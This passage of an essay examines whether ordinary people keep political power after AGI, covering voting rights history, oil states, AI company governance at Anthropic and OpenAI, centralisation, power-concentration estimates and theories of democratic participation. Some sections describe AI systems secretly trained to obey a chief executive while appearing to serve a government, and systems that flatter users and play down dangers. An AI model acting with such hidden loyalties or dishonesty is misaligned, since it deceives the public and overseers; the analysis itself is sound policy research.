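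Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations for wider voting rights: elites' values changed, rival factions within the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Which explanation is right matters a lot after automation, because politicians who compete for office want supporters whether or not those supporters have jobs. Party competition could therefore protect the vote even when people no longer have jobs and can't threaten to strike.

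### Soldiers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. Britain in 1918 seems to fit this argument. Near the end of a war fought by millions of conscripts, parliament expanded the electorate from 7.7 million to 21.4 million. It let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

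But the same law gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, while many of the younger women who had made the army's shells had to wait until 1928. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and the Soviet Union conscripted millions of men without allowing free elections. The British reform also came only months after the Russian revolution, so it is hard to tell how far Parliament acted out of gratitude to soldiers and how far out of fear of them.

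The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that stayed out. This suggests that people who fight can demand something in return, although the evidence is about taxes rather than votes.

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote from anyone as a result. Political rights can therefore outlast the state's need for mass armies. But both states still needed workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers, so these cases do not show what would happen if all these needs ended at once.

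### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their people's work. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross reported that, in data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Such comparisons can mislead, because oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that oil did not cause. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there.

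Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as early as 1800. In 2011 they reported that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose. Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the data and replied in 2014 that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, oil revenue affects politics once it reaches the government. The same could be true of revenue from AGI, and taxing its owners heavily might then make a government less dependent on everyone else.

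This evidence mainly concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. A country that already has these things when AGI arrives may also be able to keep them.

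Oil-rich dictators also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

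Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan had reason to fear a revolt and built a welfare state, while a small circle around Equatorial Guinea's president kept the money. Omanis gained health care but not the power to remove their ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would still secure such benefits after AGI, because a government with better surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear and could withdraw them.

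### How much influence voters have now

The argument assumes that ordinary people have political power to lose. Carvalho cites research showing that rich Americans already influence policy far more than the middle class or the poor. In the best-known study, from 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the views of middle-income people, people near the 90th percentile of income and organised interest groups.

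The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. The opinions of people with middle incomes made almost no difference once Gilens and Page had allowed for the opinions of the other groups.

Critics accept the data but dispute this reading. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could miss middle-class influence because the middle class and the affluent have such similar opinions. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent.

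The critics have a good case against the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. But the high rate of agreement between ordinary and richer Americans is a reason to worry about full automation. If ordinary people often get what they want because richer people want it too, they have the most to lose when the two groups' interests diverge. A manager and a warehouse worker both want low unemployment, good roads and moderate income taxes. If the manager lived on dividends and the worker on transfers paid out of those dividends, they would disagree every year about the largest item in the budget.

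### Supporting people who do not work

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, object that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. They see no inherent reason why these transfers could not continue indefinitely.

Trammell and Ho also explain how redistribution could work even if nobody needs the recipients. If one rich person cheats on her taxes, the others in effect punish her, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue her. Each pays because the rest do, so the arrangement depends on cooperation among taxpayers and not on poor people's ability to work. Trammell and Ho admit that it could break down after a shock, or if the rich agreed on new terms among themselves. They compare it to robot owners giving to everyone else only because each expects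 the others to, an arrangement that nobody proposes to rely on.

Existing transfers are weaker evidence than they look, and not only because pensioners vote. Most people who pay for disability benefits could become disabled themselves, and most expect to grow old, so they are partly buying insurance. The owner of a large and diversified AI fortune has little reason to expect she will ever need a basic income. She might support one out of decency or for the sake of relatives who own nothing, but she would mostly lack the self-interested reason that ordinary taxpayers have today.

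Kulveit and colleagues see a further problem with relying on transfers. At present the government needs money from its citizens, which gives them some power over it. If it collected the profits of AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would need money from the government instead. A programme that solved poverty could therefore make it riskier to oppose whoever ran it.

### Whether democracy can outlast its causes

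Institutions often survive the conditions that created them, partly because people organise around them. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that after the 1832 Reform Act, people in newly represented parts of England and Wales sent parliament more petitions, partly because local groups had become better at mobilising them. Activism fell in places that lost representation. Both the growth and the decline of democracy may therefore be self-reinforcing.

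An owner who backs a coup to overturn an election also takes a risk. Suppose she keeps her after-tax income if she accepts the result, keeps all her income if the coup succeeds, and loses everything if it fails. At a tax rate of 15 per cent, the coup is worth backing only if its chance of success is above 85 per cent. At a tax rate of 60 per cent, the chance only has to be above 40 per cent.

Fast growth therefore helps democracy most if voters are moderate. A tax of 2 per cent could be enough to prevent poverty in a much richer economy, and at that rate the coup would be worth backing only if its chance of success were above 98 per cent. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, similarly expects that growth and governments' capacity to respond may soften AI's effects in advanced democracies.

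However, AGI could make a coup much more likely to succeed. Today, coup leaders need thousands of officers to obey them, and many of those officers have families who would suffer. If a few people commanded an automated army, they would need hardly anyone's agreement, and AGI's owners might then lose their power along with everyone else.

The groups that defend democracy may also weaken long before full automation. Boston Review's *The Deep Structure of Democratic Crisis* argues that industrial economies helped build a coalition for democracy, supported by labour unions, and that the move away from industry has broken it up. Constitutions depend on people to enforce them, so a politician who ignores a court ruling has less to fear if the unions that once organised mass protests have few members left.

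### The power to disrupt

People can have leverage because others need them or because they can do damage. The unemployed Argentines who blocked roads had only the second kind. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on a personal blog, gives a rough formula in which a group has power if it can fight or withhold vital work, and if its members can coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to act together. Soviet workers could read and had fairly modern communications, but the state watched and censored them.

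The essay uses this formula to argue that new jobs would not restore workers' leverage. If machines ran the farms, lorries and power stations, people might still earn a living as personal chefs, fitness instructors or podcasters, but nothing essential would stop if they all went on strike. Services already make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, yet strikes in other sectors can paralyse the country. On this view, office workers have been relying on the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. The essay concedes that the claim is hard to test because, if it is true, countries could stay democratic until machines had taken over nearly all the vital physical work.

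People can disrupt an economy without going on strike, and stopping the same share of it costs the elite more as the economy grows. In the example of the elite, a strike after automation costs the elite only 2. But if protesters could stop just 0.2 per cent of an economy in which the elite earns 10,000, the elite would lose 20, more than the 15 it would spend on their schools and health care. An economy that depends on a few large data centres might be easy to disrupt on that scale. The elite would still choose repression if it cost only 3 and reliably worked, so the protesters' leverage depends heavily on whether AI makes repression cheap.

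There is some evidence that AI surveillance helps governments suppress unrest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues expect more advanced systems to predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government. Citizens could also use AI to organise, but a government that controlled the networks could read their messages or cut them off. Keeping some jobs for humans would do little to limit the government's power to suppress protest. Limits on surveillance, and rules that prevent a few people from commanding the police and the army alone, would limit that power more directly.

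Even successful disruption may not win people a share of power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that is rarely threatened has to grant the vote when a threat does come, because nobody believes its promises of future payments. People do trust those promises if the threat is nearly constant, so the elite can pay them and keep political power. Citizens who could halt the data centres at any time might therefore receive a generous income for as long as they kept that ability, but still have no vote on anything else.

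## Whether shareholders, executives or governments control AGI

Most shareholders in an AGI company neither run it nor hold public office, so they could lose their influence and still be rich. Arguments about what an elite would do with AGI often group these shareholders with the company's executives and the government of its host country.

Suppose a woman in Chicago owns $10 million of shares in an AGI company. She is entitled to a share of any dividends, but in American companies the board decides whether to pay them. If the company reinvests all its profits, she gets no income from her shares unless she sells some. She may also be able to vote on directors and mergers, but the executives decide each day which models to train, who may use them and whose instructions the models follow. The government can tax her dividends, block a merger or restrict who may use a model, as it did with two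 of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

A government's leader may not be able to override a company alone, because that power belongs to the government as a whole. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorised it. AI companies have already had disputes of this kind, including one between Anthropic and the US Department of War that Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

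### Who has the votes at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic published its plan to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
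| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Investors in the offering can buy only Class A shares. All Class A shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their holders therefore have a voting-power index of zero, like the shareholder with 49 per cent.

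Another Financial Express article reports that each founder would also own about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares after the offering, giving each of them 1.6 per cent of all votes. Together, the seven would have about 22 per cent of the Class A stock and 61 per cent of the votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special Class F share. If a simple majority of them decides, four founders with about 13 per cent of the Class A stock could outvote everyone else.

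Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement to those at other technology companies. The founders of Meta and Alphabet have shares with ten votes each, so they control most of the votes with a much smaller part of the stock, but they lose those votes if they sell the shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the special votes of Anthropic's founders do not depend on how much stock they own, and issuing new shares does not dilute them. The founders could apparently sell most of their stock and still control general votes.

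The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose most of the board, which seems to limit the founders' power. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Ordinary shareholders would then have the general votes, but the trust would still choose most of the directors.

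Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives the board some freedom to put safety before profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to strike that balance. A worker who lost her job to Claude could not bring such a case, even though she would be one of the people affected.

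### OpenAI and its foundation

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation chooses the company's directors. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a business that capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares. It said the foundation then owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest.

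The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had built AGI and become enormously profitable. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and her stake earned $5 billion. Under the cap, she would have received $1 billion and the non-profit $4 billion. Now she would keep all $5 billion, and the foundation would gain only through its own shares.

The foundation controls the company's board regardless of the size of its stake. Its Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices across OpenAI, according to the introduction to Paul Christiano's lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano sits on both the committee and the foundation's board. But when the new structure began, most of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI confidentially submitted its own listing papers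 in June 2026, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Investors therefore could not check its voting rules in a public prospectus, as they later could with Anthropic's.

Legal control failed once at OpenAI. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had the right to dismiss him, but the company needed its staff more than it needed those directors. If AGI did the staff's work, a threat to resign would achieve little. The outcome would then depend on whether the systems obeyed the board or the dismissed executive.

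Altman argues that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But a company can give billions of people access to its models without giving them a say in how it runs those models.

### Why decisions may move to the centre

Even people with full legal control may leave decisions to others who know more. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper, for example, could not easily write down for a planner everything she knows about her customers' tastes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case for local control.

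In one model, a company has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can try to learn what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if she fell out with headquarters. This improves her bargaining position, so she has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, the managers lose that fallback, but headquarters can coordinate the cafés.

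In the model, λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of its uncoordinated value that a manager could get on her own. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. But this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing by owning cafés it can't run without the managers, and total output is higher if the managers own the cafés. AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can copy.

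Headquarters can also handle only so much information. If there are *N* cafés and it can coordinate *K* of them at once, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, centralising is worthwhile only if λ, the gain from coordination, exceeds about 6.2 when headquarters can coordinate two cafés (*K* = 2), or 1.24 when it can coordinate all ten. AI raises *K*, so even small gains from coordination become a reason to centralise.

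These conditions concern total output, and the managers may still lose. Suppose a café earns $100,000 a year, and neither the manager nor headquarters can run it alone. The model divides income by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds across every order in which they could join, so each gets $50,000. If AI lets headquarters earn $90,000 without the manager, she adds only $10,000 and gets half of that, or $5,000. She loses most of her leverage even if she knows as much about her customers as before.

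Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across American private industry, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

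The examples of Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence than the market shares because they show a change in who makes decisions. A chain can also gain market share because it buys goods cheaply or has a famous brand. Nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI, and when Anthropic let a model run a small shop, the shop lost money.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that favour local decisions:

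- People may stay better at rare cases, or at work that depends on touch or on reading a face.
- Some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer, as in high-speed trading or on Mars.
- Privacy law can prevent companies from pooling data, competition law can block mergers, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot.
- The public may insist on human judges, whatever machines can do.
- AI can also give local managers knowledge that only headquarters used to have.

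They expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. Some of these exceptions would not help people keep control anyway. For example, a rover on Mars makes its own decisions but still belongs to the organisation that sent it. Laws and public preferences could protect human decision-makers for longer, provided people can still enforce them.

### Whether the people at the top could lose power too

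Kulveit and colleagues suspect that competition could eventually weaken even owners and rulers. An owner who reviews her AI's decisions may fall behind a competitor who doesn't review his. If they start with equal fortunes, and hers grows by 20 per cent a year while his grows by 25 per cent, he will be 2.3 times as rich as she is after 20 years. Owners who insist on understanding what their companies do would then control a shrinking share of the economy, and rulers would be under similar pressure from rival states.

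*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the paper gives too little reason to expect owners to lose power by handing their work to obedient AI, since they would still have their wealth. If AI systems earn no wages and own nothing, all income goes to people who own capital, and if the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. According to the notes, most people could lose their power in this way, but there is no reason why the dozens of people who run the leading states and companies should lose theirs. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and because there are so few of them, they could probably agree to prevent it.

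According to the notes, agreement is also easier when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a state gains 5 by breaking an agreed limit this year, but loses 2 in every later year because its rival breaks the limit too. After three such years, it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. But if one year's lead brings lasting military dominance, the rival cannot retaliate. Cooperation among the powerful is therefore least reliable when AI progress is fastest.

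The notes then try to improve Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In this version, about 20 leading companies in several regions sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. People get used to letting the systems pursue their own aims, and the minority who object use AI less and fall behind. This is more plausible than rulers knowingly giving up power, but it requires systems that are slightly disobedient or dishonest. If AI does what its controllers intend, the critics have the stronger case that some humans will keep power, but they do not show that ordinary shareholders will be among them. Even when AI is obedient, shareholders who cannot tell whether executives are cheating them can lose control to those executives.

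### Estimates of extreme concentration

The notes include a guess that everyone losing power to obedient AI is a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a post that also appeared in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

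Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. Their share is smaller mainly because a company has to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

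The estimates combine the author's intuitions with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. Breaking a question into smaller ones can show that guesses are inconsistent but not that they are right, and there are no past cases to check them against. The author therefore gives wide ranges, so the ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the number 23.

The 23 per cent estimate also assumes that obedient superintelligence is developed this century. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of that would put the overall probability at about 9 per cent. The other 77 per cent in the original estimate includes undemocratic outcomes. For example, it would include control of the future by 500 people, which would still leave nearly every shareholder and voter powerless.

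Concentration on that scale would far exceed anything that exists today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. But control might be hard to see from outside. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future United States in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the most material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

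### Could a company outgrow its government?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared advanced AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *All Watched Over*, an essay from July 2026, suggests that the company that owns the data centre could rule that country. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how such a company could come to threaten a state.

The leading companies are only a few months apart, but even that lead could leave every rival's system far behind if AI did most of the research on new AI. Police and armed forces might then need the leader's AI to counter crimes and attacks that used AI. The company could secretly train that AI to obey its chief executive while appearing to serve the government. Or it could keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened even the American military.

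A company that gained power through economic growth alone would probably give a government more warning than the one in Cotra's scenario. Suppose a company earns 1 per cent of world income and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the world economy grows by 5 per cent. It would take about seven years to become larger than the rest of the economy. If it grew by 20 per cent a year instead, it would take about 34 years. A government could tax it, break it up or take it over long before then. Cotra's scenario is more dangerous because military superiority could come from a secret system that never appears in the company's accounts.

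Governments have strong reasons to act early, and they have the means. Data centres are hard to hide or move because they are large and use a great deal of electricity, and governments can imprison executives. Anthropic obeyed the government's order of June 2026. But these powers depend on officials who understand what a company has built and on police who can act without its permission. A government that waited until its army ran on one company's AI might no longer be able to enforce its orders.

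Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks a partial or complete government takeover of AI companies is much more likely. That would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it could also give a president the control that shareholders and founders had lost. The government might also cooperate with the company, since a head of government working with one is among the largest routes in the Forethought post. *All Watched Over* points out that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorism, to take away people's freedoms, and argues that no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence.

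Cotra proposes two rules to prevent a company from gaining such power. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a far better system for itself. They would also have to train their models to put the law above the company's orders, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing that training. Someone outside the company would need to check that it follows both rules. Selling the models would spread access to them, though mostly to buyers who could afford to run many copies, and it would make dangerous abilities more widely available. Models that obey the law would limit a company executive more than they would limit a president whose party can rewrite the law.

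If the US government nationalised an AGI company, it would have to pay the shareholders, and the woman in Chicago might receive her full $10 million. She would then have as much control over the company as any other American voter, and the investor in Lagos would have none.

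## Theories of participation: who is owed a say and a productive role

The investor in Lagos has no say over an American AGI company. Whether that is unjust depends on what entitles a person to take part in a decision, a question philosophers call the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

### Being affected by a decision and being subject to it

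The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule available, but he saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that the friend's own people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

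In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin extended the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He argued that it must include everyone whom a decision could possibly affect, because nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the options depend on who set the agenda. Nearly everyone on Earth would then have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) adds that neighbours once had good reason to govern themselves together, because they mostly affected each other, but he thinks distance is now a poor guide to who affects whom.

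The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to people who have to obey a decision. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) bases a version of it on personal autonomy. Coercion makes one person subject to another's will, even if it leaves her with plenty of good options. A state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and on a democratic view it can do so only by letting them take part in the decision. Border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh argues that foreigners should help decide border policy.

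Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replies that preventing someone from doing one thing is different from coercing her. In one of his examples, the owner of a remote Scottish island threatens to have trespassers shot. Most people have no wish to go there, so the threat doesn't change their lives. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers that a law against murder also prevents only one kind of act, which most people have no wish to commit. If such laws needed no democratic justification, neither would much of the criminal code.

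They agree that a ban undermines autonomy if it leaves someone with too few worthwhile options. The American order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two AI models, left them many others. If AGI did nearly all the world's work, barring a country from using it might leave its people with very little, and they would then have a claim even on Miller's view.

Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle would also give votes to a great many outsiders, because states already apply some laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against terrorism and counterfeiting. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, responds that a law gives a person a claim to vote only if it actually shapes her life. American counterfeiting law does not shape the life of the farmer in Malawi. But the investor in Lagos lives on her dividends, which the United States taxes at 30 per cent and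 could tax more, so she has a fairly strong claim to a say in that tax under either principle.

### A farmer whom no law binds

Suppose an American company builds automated farms in Mozambique and sells maize in Malawi for a third of what a Malawian farmer charges. The farmer can no longer sell his surplus, so he cannot pay for school or medicine. But no American law orders him to do anything, and nobody has threatened him.

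Under the all-subjected principle, he has a claim to a say only in Malawi, where he already votes. His government could ban the maize, unless its hospitals rely on the same company's AI and it fears losing access. Under the all-affected principle, he should also have some influence over the American laws that let the company do this. Most of the writers Fung and Gray introduce would apply the principle to companies too, which would give him a claim against the company.

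Miller thinks that having a stake in a decision usually entitles a person to fair consideration rather than a vote. A job applicant should not sit on the selection committee, however much she cares about the appointment, and employees of firms bidding for a government contract should not help award it. On this view, the company or the American government should take the farmer's loss into account and might have to consult him, but need not let him vote.

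These examples work because an impartial official makes the decision and the loser can apply elsewhere. The company's directors profit from the sales that ruin him, so they are not impartial, and he may have no other way to earn money. If nobody has to answer to him, his only protection is the conscience of the people who consider his interests.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose work Fung and Gray discuss, proposes that people's bargaining power should be proportional to what they have at stake. In practice, people with more at stake often have less power. A cook who needs a job to pay her rent has more to lose than the restaurant, which is partly why she has to accept its terms. A farmer who has nothing a company wants has even less power than the cook.

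### Whether everyone would vote on everything

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Nobody could follow so many issues, and each person's vote would count for almost nothing. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one but makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose.

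The principle also faces a political obstacle. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so in a global vote on AGI's profits the rest of the world could outvote them by four to one. Goodin himself notes that voters dislike sharing the vote because it makes their own votes count for less. Middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 were reluctant to extend it to workers.

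Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, answers the objection by counting only effects on a person's ability to develop her talents and govern her own life. Losing food or schooling would count, but missing a sold-out film would not. Warren adds that influence need not mean a vote. The farmer might instead have the right to sue the company, or an organisation might represent him on an international body that regulates AI exports. Either option is far more practical than a world election, but it helps him only if the company has to obey the court or regulator.

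Goodin suggests letting outsiders vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal countries divide issues between levels of government. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, would instead weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Suppose the maize sales cost 5 million African farmers $500 a year each and bring 330 million Americans $5 each through taxes on the company. The farmers would lose by 66 to 1 if every vote counted equally, but would win by $2.5 billion to $1.65 billion if votes were weighted by the money at stake.

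But if the company's founder also stood to gain $1 billion, her vote alone would reverse the result. Weighting votes by money would favour the richest people. The farmers would do much better if the weights reflected how badly each person needed the money, but then someone would have to measure need, and the result would depend on who measured it.

Miller would consider not only who votes but also where a decision applies and which issues it covers, both of which a state can change. For example, Malawi and the United States could sign a treaty that lets Malawi close its market to machine-grown food without losing access to AI. A Malawian farmer would then not need a vote in the United States, as long as someone could hold it to the treaty.

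### If someone else would decide better

Suppose an AGI company's owner, or an AI system she controls, would make better decisions for the people of Ohio than they make for themselves. Whether Ohioans should still vote depends on why democracy is valuable.

Instrumental defences of democracy are based on its results. Sen, for example, argues that elections help to prevent famines. Others cite the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, and they choose independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

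An AI system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would do better. But the voters could ask it for advice and then vote, so its skill is a good reason to consult it but does not yet justify letting it decide. If everyone followed the same advice, however, their 10,001 votes would contain no more information than one, and whoever controlled the system could control the result.

A benevolent owner would treat people well without the threat of an election, so the instrumental case for voting is weaker under such an owner. It still holds, because people would need some way to know that she was benevolent, and to remove her or her heir if either stopped treating them well.

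Well-meant aid can also do harm when the people it is meant to help have no influence over it. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation gave about $100 million to fight AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell sharply, but deaths of infants and of women in childbirth rose. Some critics blame the foundation's high salaries, which they think drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, two of the writers in the volume, argue that the foundation should have given the people of Botswana a say even if its money had done only good. They consider it disrespectful to decide what is good for other adults without asking them.

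This last argument is non-instrumental, since it does not depend on results. Abizadeh gives another non-instrumental argument, which is that an enlightened autocrat's subjects could not see themselves as the authors of his laws, even if those laws were perfectly just. Abizadeh leaves open why authorship matters. A reliably good ruler would make it unnecessary if it matters only because it protects people from bad laws, but no ruler could replace it if it is part of being free under a law. The philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that knowing better than other people does not by itself give experts the right to rule them.

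It is hard to believe that a voter is an author of the laws when she is one of 100 million and her side lost. A defence of participation based on equality does better here, because it requires only that nobody has more of a say than she does. Rule by the benevolent owner fails this requirement, because one person has all the say.

This doesn't prove that equal votes should always outweigh better results. If an AI system could halve child deaths, it would be terrible to refuse to use it for the sake of the parents' equality. But the parents could vote to put the system in charge of the health service and keep the right to reverse that decision. They would lose that right only if they let someone make the arrangement permanent, or came to depend on the system so much that they could no longer run hospitals without it.

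There is a little evidence on how much people want to take part themselves. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, people joined a discussion with AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took part on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model received their views and divided the budget alone.

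Most people preferred to take part themselves, but having an agent closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and direct discussion, and 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction. The other participants in every discussion were machines and nobody's own money was at stake, so people might care more about taking part in a real election. In separate tests with simulated people, agents had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, so giving everyone an agent would not guarantee everyone an equal say.

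### The generous owner

In a hypothetical country, one man owns all the AGI and pays every resident $60,000 a year. He has never missed a payment or asked for anything in return, but he could legally stop at any time. If freedom means that nobody interferes with what you do, these residents are freer than most workers today.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say they are not free, because he defines freedom as the absence of domination. As Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain in *Rule by Automation*, one agent dominates another if he can deliberately interfere with her choices and nothing controls how he uses that power. The standard example is a kind slave owner who never gives an order. The idea is much older than Pettit. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* quotes Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, who held that a man was still a slave if he served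 "the best and gentlest man in the world".

People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. A journalist who discovered that the AGI's owner had bribed a judge would fail it if she, her parents and her children all lived on his money. Even if she were quite sure of his good nature, she might hesitate to publish.

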